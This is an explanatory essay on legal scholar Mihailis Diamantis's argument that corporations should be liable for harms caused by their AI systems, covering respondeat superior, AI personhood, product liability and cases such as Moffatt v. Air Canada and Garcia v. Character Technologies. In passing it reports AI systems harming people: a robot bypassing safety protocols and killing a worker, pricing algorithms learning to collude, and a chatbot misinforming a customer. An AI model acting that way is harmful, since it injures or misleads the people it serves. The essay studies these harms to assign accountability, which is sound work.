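# Mihailis Diamantis on the AI accountability gap and why corporations must answer

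## The gap in liability when no employee is at fault

When a company's employee injures someone on the job, US law usually lets the victim sue the company as well as the employee. Software now does much of the work employees used to do, such as approving loans, setting prices, trading shares and driving, and it injures people too. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues that many of these injuries fall into an accountability gap, where no one is liable because an algorithm caused the harm, though someone would be if a human had done the same thing. By "algorithm" he means an AI system, above all one that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He thinks the corporation that controls the system and profits from it should answer for the harm.

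Diamantis is a law professor at the University of Iowa College of Law and has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University. From 2009 to 2012 he was an associate at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, where his practice included white-collar crime. He has made his case about AI mainly in a series of law review articles. His December 2024 CV also lists a book, *Law and Philosophy of the Corporate Person*, as forthcoming from Cambridge University Press.

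### Acts, mental states and employees

Most crimes and many civil wrongs require both an injurious act and a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Diamantis (2020), in *The Body Corporate*, illustrates the difference with someone who trips over an extension cord and gets hurt. If the defendant put the cord there, he caused the harm, but he is culpable only if he knew, or should have known, that someone might walk past. The act connects the harm to a person, and the mental state determines whether that person deserves blame. Someone who merely hopes for a neighbour's death has committed no offence, because he has not acted. Lawyers use "act" here to mean a physical movement, voluntary or not, and consider the person's mental state separately.

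Under the law, only a person can act or have a mental state. A corporation is a legal person, meaning that it can hold rights and duties and can sue and be sued. So when a statute penalises "any person" who submits a false claim to the government, it covers companies as well as human beings. But it is unclear how a company could do this, since it has no hand to sign the claim and no brain to know that the claim is false. A Missouri court in the mid-nineteenth century concluded from this kind of reasoning that a bank could not commit an assault.

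Judges later solved the puzzle by borrowing a much older rule from the law of agency, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). The rule treats what employees do and think in the course of their work as the corporation's own acts and thoughts. In 1909, the Supreme Court accepted that the government could punish a company for a crime based on its agents' knowledge and intent.

The rule has two conditions, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) shows that both are easy to meet. The employee must be acting within the scope of employment, but this can include disobeying orders. The employee must also have some intent to benefit the company, but it can be a side motive, and the plan can fail completely. Most scholars, including Diamantis, think the rule reaches too far when a rogue employee defeats a company's honest efforts to obey the law. For algorithms, Diamantis argues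 that the rule doesn't reach far enough. However generously courts read the two conditions, they apply them to human beings, and a program has neither a job nor an intention to benefit anyone.

One part of the gap is the missing mental state. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, a September 2019 blog post announcing a longer article, Diamantis pointed out that insider trading requires knowledge of inside information and that price fixing requires an agreement. If a bank's trading program uses confidential information and no employee knows about it, a court has no employee's knowledge to attribute to the bank. A later working paper, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, agrees that rules requiring knowledge or intent leave such gaps.

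By 2021 Diamantis had turned to the problem of the missing act, which he considered logically prior to the problem of intent. Arizona's reckless-driving statute, for instance, applies to someone who drives a vehicle in reckless disregard for the safety of others. A prosecutor must show that someone drove the vehicle before arguing that the driver was reckless, so a reform that dealt only with intent would not help when there was no driver.

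### How software can do harm with no one at fault

Existing law can handle some harm done through algorithms. Two sellers of posters on Amazon Marketplace agreed to stop competing with each other and wrote the agreement into their pricing software. One seller's program found the lowest price offered by anyone outside the conspiracy and set a price just below it, and the other seller's program matched that price. After that, the software ran the scheme with little human involvement beyond occasional spot checks. Diamantis takes the case from a 2017 speech by Andrew Finch, then a senior antitrust official at the Department of Justice, which had no difficulty bringing criminal charges. Because people had formed the plan and used the software to carry it out, prosecutors could charge executives and attribute their collusion to their companies under respondeat superior.

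Suppose instead that each seller, without any agreement, installs a learning program, tells it to maximise profit and leaves it alone. By trial and error, the programs settle on high, matching prices, because undercutting the other seller only sets off a price war. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, whose work Diamantis cites, have produced this kind of pattern in simulations. Customers lose just as much as in the poster case, but no human agreed to anything. As of 2021, Diamantis wrote, no antitrust case had yet alleged purely algorithmic collusion.

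A machine-learning system can do things that nobody told it to do. In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule and has to anticipate each input. In machine learning, the programmer sets a goal, feeds the program many examples and scores its attempts, and the program adjusts itself until it scores well. (Diamantis describes this as the program updating its own code, though training usually changes the numerical settings inside a model and leaves the code around it alone.) The finished system may reach the goal in a way its makers never imagined. Diamantis points out that this is much of its value, just as an employer gets more from staff who can apply an instruction sensibly to a new situation than from staff who do exactly what they are told. But it also means the system will sometimes do something bad that its makers did not expect.

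The resulting AI system is often so complicated that no one can read it afterwards and say why it behaved as it did. This affects whether fault can be proved, as well as whether anyone was at fault. A victim who suspects that an engineer was careless may have no way to show it.

How companies organise the work adds to the problem. Large teams build the most sophisticated systems, and each member's contribution may be necessary for the misbehaviour but not sufficient to cause it. Respondeat superior works best when a court can attribute one employee's wrong to the company. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed prosecutors to add together what several bank employees separately knew, but the idea has had limited uptake elsewhere. The team may not even work for the company in question, since one firm may design the algorithm, a second use it and a third own the hardware that runs it. Harm can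 come from an unlucky combination of the three, even if none of them made a mistake.

All this makes it plausible that software can injure people while every human involved is innocent. Diamantis supports the point with technical and legal commentary, including a law firm's warning that a well-intentioned algorithm can still discriminate. He does not count cases, so his evidence does not show how often this happens, and his argument relies heavily on the two deaths he describes at the start of the 2021 article.

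### Wanda Holbrook and Elaine Herzberg

In 2015 Wanda Holbrook was working in a car-parts plant in Michigan when an assembly robot bypassed safety protocols, entered an area where it should not have been and crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies for wrongful death. Diamantis points out that the husband could not argue directly that one of the defendants had killed his wife, so he had to look for an earlier negligent act that had indirectly led to her death. In August 2019 the court ruled for one defendant, the robot maker Nachi, without a trial. Diamantis's account ends in November 2020, with other defendants still in the case and no settlement.

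The story is terrible, but it may not illustrate the gap. Diamantis describes a robot that got past safeguards, not one that had taught itself something its makers could not foresee. Michigan, like other states, generally stops workers from suing their own employer over an accident and gives them workers' compensation instead. That rule shields the most obvious defendant, the plant's owner, whatever kind of machine caused the accident. Diamantis also accepts that if no company had been able to monitor the robot or shut it down, the employee who authorised its use would have been at fault under Michigan's wrongful death statute.

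An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the street in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber settled with her family within days, so no court ruled on its civil liability, and prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. Diamantis quotes a journalist who wrote that the driver had not killed Herzberg, because there was no driver. He replies that Uber was the person in control of the car and that everyone had overlooked it, which is the thesis of his article.

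Uber also had a safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the system and take over if necessary. She seems to have been looking down when the car crashed. Diamantis discusses her in a footnote, where he observes that people who monitor self-driving cars predictably lose attention. An Arizona grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

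Vasquez's plea came two years after the article and is hard to reconcile with its statement that no legally responsible natural person was driving, because endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness. If someone working for Uber was reckless on the job, respondeat superior allows that recklessness to be attributed to Uber. In the Herzberg case, the state prosecuted the person in the seat but not the company that had designed the system and put her there, which looks more like a choice about whom to pursue than a gap in the doctrine. That choice may well be unjust, and it fits Diamantis's broader complaint that companies escape liability. But prosecutors would not have needed a new rule about algorithms to charge Uber on the basis of what Vasquez did, though they would still have had to prove the case.

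### The incentive to automate

Diamantis also worries that the gap may grow by itself. If a company is liable for what its employees do but not for what its algorithms do, replacing an employee with an algorithm removes a legal risk. In the 2019 post, Diamantis predicted that companies would therefore automate too early. Safe systems take years of building, testing, cautious pilots and repeated corrections, but a company that will not pay for the harm its algorithms cause has less reason to wait. The 2021 article adds that companies may automate even where it would otherwise be neither profitable nor good for society, because the victims in effect subsidise the switch.

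The argument is sound economic reasoning if the gap is real and managers know about it, but the evidence is weaker. When Diamantis repeats the argument near the end of the 2021 article, he cites his own 2019 post, which in turn cites a remark by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, about not wanting "a commercial race to the bottom". In the abstract of the next article in the series, *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis states as a fact that some corporations have already discovered the loophole and are rapidly automating to limit their liability.

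Companies automate partly because software is cheaper, faster or better at the task, and those reasons would apply under any liability rule. The spread of automation therefore cannot show that companies are also trying to avoid liability. Better evidence would be internal documents in which managers compare the legal risk of using staff with that of using software, or a finding that companies automate fastest in the jobs where employee misconduct costs them most. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to predict that the liability gap encourages automation, but the size of the effect is unknown.

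### How wide the gap is

Maarten Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven in Belgium, does not accept that ordinary law has such a gap. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he argues that tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. He thinks legal scholars have exaggerated how strange AI is. A particular error may be unpredictable, but the type of output an existing system will produce is generally foreseeable. For example, the developers of a self-driving car know that it will sometimes misread the road, even though they don't know which bend it will misread.

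Negligence requires a duty to take care, a failure to take it, and resulting harm, but nobody has to have intended or predicted the exact accident. A developer can fail by releasing an unreliable system or giving poor instructions, and a hospital can fail by relying on an outdated diagnostic tool when better ones are available. Causation may be hard to prove, but Herbosch notes that courts already face the same difficulty in medical malpractice, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He also cites a 2024 Canadian decision against Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and, without needing to find an employee at fault, held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

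For physical injuries, the gap is probably narrower than Diamantis's opening examples suggest. He partly concedes this when he says in the 2019 post that respondeat superior may help where a law requires only recklessness or negligence, though he insists that algorithms will often do harm without even that much fault on anyone's part. Herbosch's argument also has limits, since it covers tort but not criminal law. He acknowledges that a company using AI does not always owe a duty of care to the people affected, and that negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for purely financial loss. Price fixing, insider trading and intentional discrimination mostly cause financial harm, and the rules against them require an agreement, knowledge or a purpose. Diamantis's case is strongest for these harms, because negligence law does little for the victims even when it is applied carefully.

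Maximilian Kiener raised a philosophical objection in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that harm done by AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His model case is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation.

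Kiener then imagines an engineer whose software speeds a car up when it detects a gap in the fog, and an owner who has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The crash happens only because of both choices, and both people are answerable for it, as are any testers, designers and regulators who contributed.

An explanation does not compensate the victim, and Kiener says his subject is morality, not legal liability. Someone who is answerable in his sense can still escape blame and legal redress by showing due care, so everyone in the chain could give a satisfactory answer and the victim could still receive no compensation. Kiener also notes that an abundance of answerable people creates a dilemma, because holding everyone responsible is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary. Diamantis similarly says in the 2021 article that there will often be many actors behind an algorithmic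 injury and that the law needs a principled way to choose among them. He proposes a test of control and benefit.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a related issue. It bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants in California courts can therefore no longer use an argument like Air Canada's.

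The statute removes an excuse, but plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault, so the designer, owner and user of a system can go on blaming one another. The statute also does not treat an algorithm's actions as those of the company that runs it, and it does not affect criminal prosecutions. A customer who sued the two sellers whose programs learned to match prices would still have to prove an agreement, even though no human made one.

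## Why Diamantis rejects AI personhood, engineer liability and strict product liability

In *Who Pays for AI Injury*, a short summary of the 2021 article, Diamantis says it would be unjust to leave victims to bear these losses, because an injury is no less serious when an algorithm causes it. He also thinks it would be unfair, since everyone gains from automation while a few people get hurt. The law already has rules for weighing a victim's interests against a defendant's, but he writes that it lacks a suitable defendant. The obvious candidates are the algorithm itself, the people who built it and, under product liability law, its manufacturer.

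### Making the algorithm a legal person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to regard it as a tool of its maker, owner or user. The resolution was not binding and listed the status as only one long-term option, but it gave the idea more prominence than ever before.

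Diamantis replied the same year in *Of, for, and by the People*, an article he wrote with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyer Thomas Grant. The article credits its three authors equally, though Bryson (2018) wrote in *How do we hold AI itself accountable* that the two lawyers had "way more influence" on it than she did.

The three authors accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person. Legal personality is a useful fiction, and states have granted it to companies, to a river in New Zealand and to the Bank for International Settlements. A legislature can also grant some rights and duties without the others. The authors therefore treat the question as a practical one of whether a particular right or duty for machines would serve the people the legal system exists to protect. If a human's moral rights conflicted with equally weighty rights of a machine, they would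 put the human first, which they admit is speciesism.

Their main worry is that people would use an AI "person" to escape their own liabilities. They compare it to the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. The price collapsed and the Council could not pay its debts. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let the creditors recover from the member states, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council. A company could similarly assign its riskiest work to a robot with its own legal personality and no money. Courts rarely and unpredictably look behind an artificial person to the people using it, and they may find nobody if the robot acts without human direction.

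In the 2021 article Diamantis adds several objections to AI personhood. Courts and legislatures would have to rework much existing law, and he doesn't expect Congress to act soon. He thinks it is far from clear that algorithms meet the conditions of personhood, or ever could. They have no bodies to jail and no money to pay a judgment. He also warns that rights tend to follow duties. The lawyers who first treated corporations as persons could hardly have predicted that companies would assert rights to religious freedom and political speech against human beings.

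Lawrence Solum, a law professor, took AI personhood seriously as early as 1992, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. He asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing money on someone else's behalf. One objection was that the program could not compensate the beneficiary for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could carry insurance. A legislature could go further and make adequate insurance a condition of AI personhood. The 2017 article considers a similar idea, that creators should put up an initial fund, and objects that the money can run out. Compulsory insurance deals with that problem better than a one-off deposit.

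Some of the other objections are weaker than they look. Corporations have no bodies to jail either, but the law still punishes them. If legal personality is a useful fiction, as the 2017 article says, an algorithm doesn't need a mind to qualify for it. And if legal personality is divisible, a legislature could give an algorithm a duty to pay damages and no right to free speech. The warning about rights is therefore a prediction about what courts and legislatures would do later. The history of corporate rights makes it reasonable, but a legal person doesn't have to have those rights.

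Companies could still use AI personhood to evade liability. In practice, the company that runs an AI person would pay its insurance premiums. If the damage exceeded the policy limit, the victim would not be fully compensated, while the company would keep its other assets. Suing the company directly reaches the same money without the limit. Companies can already protect their assets in a similar way by putting risky work into a subsidiary that has few of its own, so refusing personhood to AI would not end evasion, but there is no good reason to give companies another way to do it.

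Someone might also defend AI personhood for the AI's own sake. The 2017 article argues that there is no agreed test for when a being has moral rights, and that nobody is obliged to build machines that would have them. These are good reasons for caution about what to build, but they have little bearing on what people would owe such a machine if somebody built one anyway. The article's conclusion that synthetic entities should "never become persons, either in law or fact" therefore goes further than its argument.

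Like Diamantis, most lawmakers who have addressed AI personhood have rejected it. In October 2020 the European Parliament said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes ruling out personhood for AI.

The idea also failed when a company tried to use it. Herbosch cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could book at full price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

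The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision is weak as a precedent because it was a small claim, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers noted that Air Canada never explained its reasoning. But it shows how quickly a company may try to shift responsibility for a customer's loss to an algorithm, even when no statute encourages this.

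An American judge has also declined to treat a chatbot as a person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that the Bill of Rights doesn't protect a chatbot, but allowed the chatbot's maker to invoke its users' free-speech rights. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Companies can evidently seek constitutional protection for an algorithm's output even when the algorithm isn't a person, so denying personhood won't prevent every conflict over rights that Diamantis fears.

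### Relying on individual engineers

Employees are already personally liable for wrongs they commit at work, so a careless engineer could be sued. Diamantis argues from the history of corporate liability that this is rarely enough. Most employees could not pay for a serious injury. They are also hard to identify, a problem he illustrates by quoting a 1999 Justice Department memorandum. Several divisions may share responsibility, records and staff may be spread over different countries, and the people at fault may have changed jobs or retired by the time anyone investigates. When software is involved, large engineering teams and outside suppliers make it even harder to identify who was at fault.

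He also thinks that pursuing individuals does not address the organisation's part in the harm. If managers reward fast releases and ignore bad test results, dismissing the engineer who released a dangerous system leaves the next engineer under the same pressure.

The case for personal liability is that when a company is fined, the managers who made the decision may lose nothing. The shareholders pay, including some who may have bought their shares after the wrongdoing. A manager who could go to prison has a much stronger reason to stop an unsafe launch. The Justice Department accepted much of this argument in 2015, when Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general, told its lawyers to focus on individuals from the start of every corporate investigation.

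That argument is better suited to senior executives than to ordinary engineers, and the *Garcia* case shows that even executives can be hard to hold liable. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, alleging that the founders had personally coded and designed much of the underlying model. Garcia could easily identify the founders, and they could presumably pay damages after a $2.7 billion licensing deal between their company and Google.

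The corporate form made it harder for Garcia to sue the company's two founders. She conceded that the Florida court had no ordinary basis for jurisdiction over them, so she had to argue that the company was merely their alter ego, which meant showing that they had dominated it and used it improperly. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recorded her allegation that the deal under which Google rehired them left behind "a shell of a company". The judge gave her 90 days to look for evidence on jurisdiction.

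Holding individuals responsible also encourages companies to supply a scapegoat. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) warns that a company may station a person beside an AI system partly for legal protection. This person often cannot understand the system well enough to intervene sensibly, but takes the blame when its design fails. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber, which resembles this pattern.

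Corporate liability doesn't release the individual, so the law can hold both liable. When an executive knowingly launches a dangerous system, prosecutors should be able to charge the executive and the company. But personal liability alone is not enough, because victims get nothing from it when everyone involved acted reasonably.

### Strict product liability

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone is liable even if it took every possible care. Lawmakers adopted this rule because manufacturers can usually prevent such injuries most cheaply and because victims could seldom prove which worker had made a mistake. Diamantis has much the same reasons for wanting corporations to answer for algorithms, so product liability is the most serious rival to his proposal.

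His claim about bystanders does not hold up. Diamantis acknowledges that some states let injured bystanders sue, but says the general rule still limits product claims to users and consumers. That rule would exclude Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, and Wanda Holbrook, whose employer was the robot's user. He relies on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law that took no position on bystanders, and on the Supreme Court of Oklahoma's *Woods v. Fruehauf Trailer Corp* (1988).

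Courts had allowed injured bystanders to sue manufacturers long before Diamantis wrote. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a case about a pedestrian hit by a road grader. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, all the other states that had faced the question had already done the same. In Michigan, where Holbrook died, the state's highest court had allowed an injured bystander to sue a manufacturer in 1965. Even in Oklahoma, the restriction to users and consumers looks narrower than Diamantis suggests. Phillips Murrah's *Overview of Oklahoma Product Liability Law* (2015), a law firm's guide, discusses it as a rule about failure to warn, which is only one kind of product claim.

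Diamantis's argument against strict product liability is stronger for software that a company builds for itself. US law usually defines a product as something distributed commercially. Diamantis accepts that the software in a self-driving car sold to consumers probably qualifies, but a bank doesn't distribute its lending model, nor a hedge fund its trading program. Uber was developing its test car's system for its own use, so that system might not have counted as a product either.

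*Garcia* has made it easier to call software a product, but it doesn't remove this difficulty. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks and the chatbots' imitation of human mannerisms, and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. That line will be hard to draw for a chatbot, because its design does harm through its words. The judge drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver and alleged that the app had distracted the driver. But both companies had released their apps to the public, so neither ruling helps someone who is denied a loan because of a bank's private model.

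*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the decision as a sign that existing law can handle AI harms without new doctrines. But Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. The judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, and no trial tested them because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

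The European Union has gone further by legislation. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the directive covers stand-alone software, software supplied as an online service and AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a manufacturer, which DataGuidance quotes, includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use", so a delivery company that writes the software for its own robots could be liable to a pedestrian one of them injures. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Diamantis's objection about in-house software is therefore much weaker in Europe where the injury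 is physical.

Diamantis says any scheme of AI liability must choose among the several firms that contributed to an injury, and product liability already has rules for doing so. In *Garcia*, the judge let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology and taken a substantial part in integrating it. Under the EU directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. These rules may work less well in practice, since Tschider points out that AI developers use contracts to limit their liability or shift it to others. But Diamantis's own proposal must also choose among firms, so the difficulty is no greater for product liability.

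Diamantis's worry that product liability would slow innovation is harder to assess. He says its "defining feature is strict imbalance" and that it could put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. He cites forecasts of what AI will add to the economy, including a consultancy's estimate that it could double the rate of growth by 2035, but no estimate of how much liability would slow AI's development. The worry is also in tension with his own argument that companies automate too early when they don't pay for the resulting harm.

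The "strict" in strict product liability is also somewhat misleading. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, and in design cases many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That test is close to the negligence standard Diamantis prefers.

Diamantis is right that product liability leads only to civil remedies. A court can order a manufacturer to pay damages, and sometimes punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but it cannot convict the company of a crime. He thinks the worst corporate conduct calls for the public condemnation that a conviction carries. But he would not make product liability criminal, because punishing people without proof of blame would weaken the authority of criminal law.

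The most important limit on strict product liability is the type of harm it covers. The *Restatement* passage that Diamantis quotes, mainly for what it says about users and consumers, applies strict liability only to "physical harm" to people or their property. The EU directive likewise excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy when they occur on their own. However broadly a court defined "product", neither set of rules would give a claim to a borrower whom a lending model rejects because of her race, or to the overcharged customers in the price-matching example.

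## When an algorithm's act counts as the corporation's

The law creates corporations and determines which events count as their acts, and its rules for doing so have changed before. Under the old ultra vires doctrine (Latin for "beyond the powers"), a corporation could not act outside the purposes in its charter, whatever its employees did in its name. The law has since dropped that limit. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis asks judges to make another such change and treat some of what algorithms do as the corporation's own acts. He argues that the reasons for respondeat superior apply to algorithms as well as employees.

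### The reasons behind employer liability

Courts have long justified respondeat superior by employers' control over their staff. An employer can give orders, set pay, and train, monitor and dismiss people. All this costs money, and a company that never paid for its employees' wrongs would do too little of it. Liability gives the company a reason to keep supervising until further supervision would cost more than the harm it would prevent, and the company is best placed to judge where that point is. Diamantis treats the requirement that the employee was acting within the scope of employment as a rough check that the employer had control.

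Control explains how liability prevents harm, but not why it is fair. When a corporation pays damages, the cost falls on its shareholders, employees and creditors, hardly any of whom could have stopped the wrong. Diamantis answers that these people also gain when the company does well, so they should share its losses. Likewise, a company that keeps the gains from its employees' work should bear the harm that work does to others. Requiring that the employee meant to benefit the company is a rough test of whether the company stood to gain. He admits in a footnote that the argument works best for shareholders, who gain and lose in proportion to what they own. The employees who get the biggest bonuses when the company does well are probably also the safest when it does badly.

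Both reasons apply fairly easily to algorithms. A company can choose training data carefully, test a system before release, audit it afterwards, monitor it with software as it runs, and update it when problems appear. It can also shut the system down, as Microsoft did in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages. Because algorithms cost money to run, a company will normally use only those it expects to gain from.

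Diamantis concludes that such an algorithm is part of the corporation's body. When a person signs a cheque, she acts through her hand, and nobody treats the hand as a separate agent. The comparison shows why the algorithm doesn't have to be a person. But an employee is a closer match, because employees and learning systems both pursue goals in ways the company may not expect, whereas people move their hands directly. Unlike a hand, which belongs to one body, an algorithm can also involve several companies, and this causes most of the proposal's difficulties.

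The reasons for respondeat superior do not require extending it to algorithms, since a legal duty to test software carefully would also encourage prevention. Diamantis argues for extending it largely on practical grounds, because judges made the doctrine and could extend it without waiting for a legislature.

### Why the test needs both control and benefit

Diamantis measures a company's control over an algorithm by its powers to design the algorithm, shut it down, modify it and override its decisions. A company can hold a power indirectly if it has the legal or economic influence to make another company exercise that power. No single power is decisive, but a company with more of them has more control. He rejects simpler tests such as ownership, because different companies may design, own, use and maintain the same system. A company meets the benefit condition if it claims substantial benefits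 from what the algorithm produces.

If control alone were the test, companies would be liable too often. Diamantis imagines a company that designed a social media platform and can change it, override it or take it down. However responsibly the company behaves, some users may send offensive messages, infringe copyright or steal identities. He thinks holding the company automatically liable for this would be unfair and discourage innovation. He points to section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, and partly credits it for the dominance of American social networks.

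A test based on benefit alone would also reach too far. Diamantis cites estimates that Google makes about $10 to $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500. Users therefore get most of the benefit. But if the search engine misuses someone's personal data, it would make little sense to hold a firm liable for relying on Google and let Google's owner, Alphabet, off.

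Under Diamantis's solution, the beneficial-control account, an algorithm's act is the corporation's act only if the corporation has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. The firm that relies on Google doesn't control it and so is not liable. Diamantis says the platform company fails the benefit condition as long as it does not profit from the illegal use.

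Diamantis's platform example doesn't work as he describes it. He defines benefit by what the company gets from the algorithm as a whole, and a platform company gets a great deal from its platform. But he spares the company by asking whether it gained from the particular misuse. Uber would escape by that measure too, since it gained nothing from hitting Elaine Herzberg. A better reason to spare the platform company is that the user sent the offensive message and the algorithm merely carried it, so there is no algorithmic act to attribute. That reason is weaker if the platform's recommendation system pushes the message to thousands of people who never asked for it.

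The search example has a similar problem. If Alphabet fails a benefit test because its users gain more than it does, it also fails the joint test, and nobody is accountable for what the search engine does. The benefit condition makes sense only if it requires a company to gain a lot, rather than to gain the most.

### Uber and Ventra Ionia

Uber is the easy case. It designed, monitored and modified its self-driving system, and could override the system or take the cars off the road, as it did after the crash. Diamantis says there is "no question" that Uber claimed substantial benefits. But Uber was still testing the car, so most of the benefit lay in the future. The benefit condition therefore has to cover profits a company only hopes for. Respondeat superior can likewise apply even when an employee's plan to benefit the company fails completely.

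Ventra Ionia, the manufacturer that employed Wanda Holbrook, is a harder case. It clearly gained from the robot that killed her, but does not seem to have designed the robot. Diamantis could not tell from public information whether the company could modify the robot, shut it down or override it. If it could do none of these things, the robot's act was not Ventra Ionia's. He suggests that the robot's designer or maker, or whichever company could monitor, update and shut it down, might then be the defendant.

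The suggestion about the designer doesn't fit his own test well. A firm that designed the robot and sold it outright would have one of the test's four powers, which may not amount to substantial control. A company that still maintained the robot and could change its software would fit the test much better.

### Which company answers

The liable company may therefore be the system's designer, its user or a contractor that maintains it. Several companies may also have enough control to be liable at once. Diamantis compares this to product liability, where plaintiffs often sue more than one firm. His account includes no formula for dividing liability among them.

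Huberman (2021) proposed a simpler rule in the same month, in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. The person or company that deploys an autonomous machine would be liable for the torts the machine commits in the course of deployment. The machine would count as a legal agent, able to act on someone's behalf, without being a legal person.

Victims would find this rule easier to use, because they can usually see who was operating a machine but not who has the power to change it. Diamantis's test is better at reaching the company that can fix the problem. A shop that leases a cleaning robot can switch it off, but perhaps only the maker can retrain it. In principle the shop could pay the victim and then recover the money from the maker, but this is difficult in practice, at least for software used to hire and manage staff. Tippett (2026), in *The HR Software Loophole*,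 reports that employers have mostly failed to make software companies share the cost when their products contribute to discrimination or wage theft.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software company directly. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, let his claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated some of their candidate screening to it. Her order did not decide whether the software had discriminated, and in March 2026 the parties were still arguing over an early appeal.

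The result resembles what Diamantis wants, since the company behind the algorithm has to defend itself. But the agent in Lin's order is Workday, not its software. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) discusses a difficulty with this theory, which is that the common law requires a principal to control its agent, and an employer seldom controls how a vendor's software works. Chang argues that Lin's reasoning already resolves this difficulty.

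Under Diamantis's test, a court would ask whether Workday could redesign, change or switch off its own software and whether it profited from it. The answer to both questions is probably yes. This would avoid the difficulty, because the court would not have to ask whether the employers controlled Workday.

### Vague thresholds and divided control

"Substantial" control and "substantial" benefits have no fixed threshold. Diamantis concedes that trials would be expensive and their results hard to predict. He still prefers a flexible standard to a rigid rule, and notes that courts already apply phrases like "reckless disregard" in workplace safety cases. Companies could rearrange their contracts to stay just outside a rule that specified one or two decisive powers and a sum of money, and new technology would soon make such a rule obsolete.

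That is a reasonable defence for civil claims but a weaker one for crimes, because a defendant should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. Vagueness also undermines prevention, since a company needs to know whether an algorithm is legally its own to decide how much to spend on making it safe. Courts could reduce the uncertainty by presuming that a company controls any system it can update and shut down, unless the company proves otherwise.

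Companies might also try to avoid liability by giving up control. Russell (2026) describes how this already happens with gig workers. Drivers for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash have considerable freedom in how they work, which helps shield the platforms from liability when a driver injures someone, because respondeat superior depends on control. A company could similarly pay a supplier to run its algorithm.

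Diamantis's best answer is the idea of indirect power. A parent company that put a risky system into a subsidiary with no money would still have control, because it could order the subsidiary to shut the system down. This would be a bigger change than he suggests, since courts normally treat parent and subsidiary as separate persons. It could also catch too many companies. A large customer might count as controlling a supplier's algorithm simply because the supplier was anxious to keep the customer's business.

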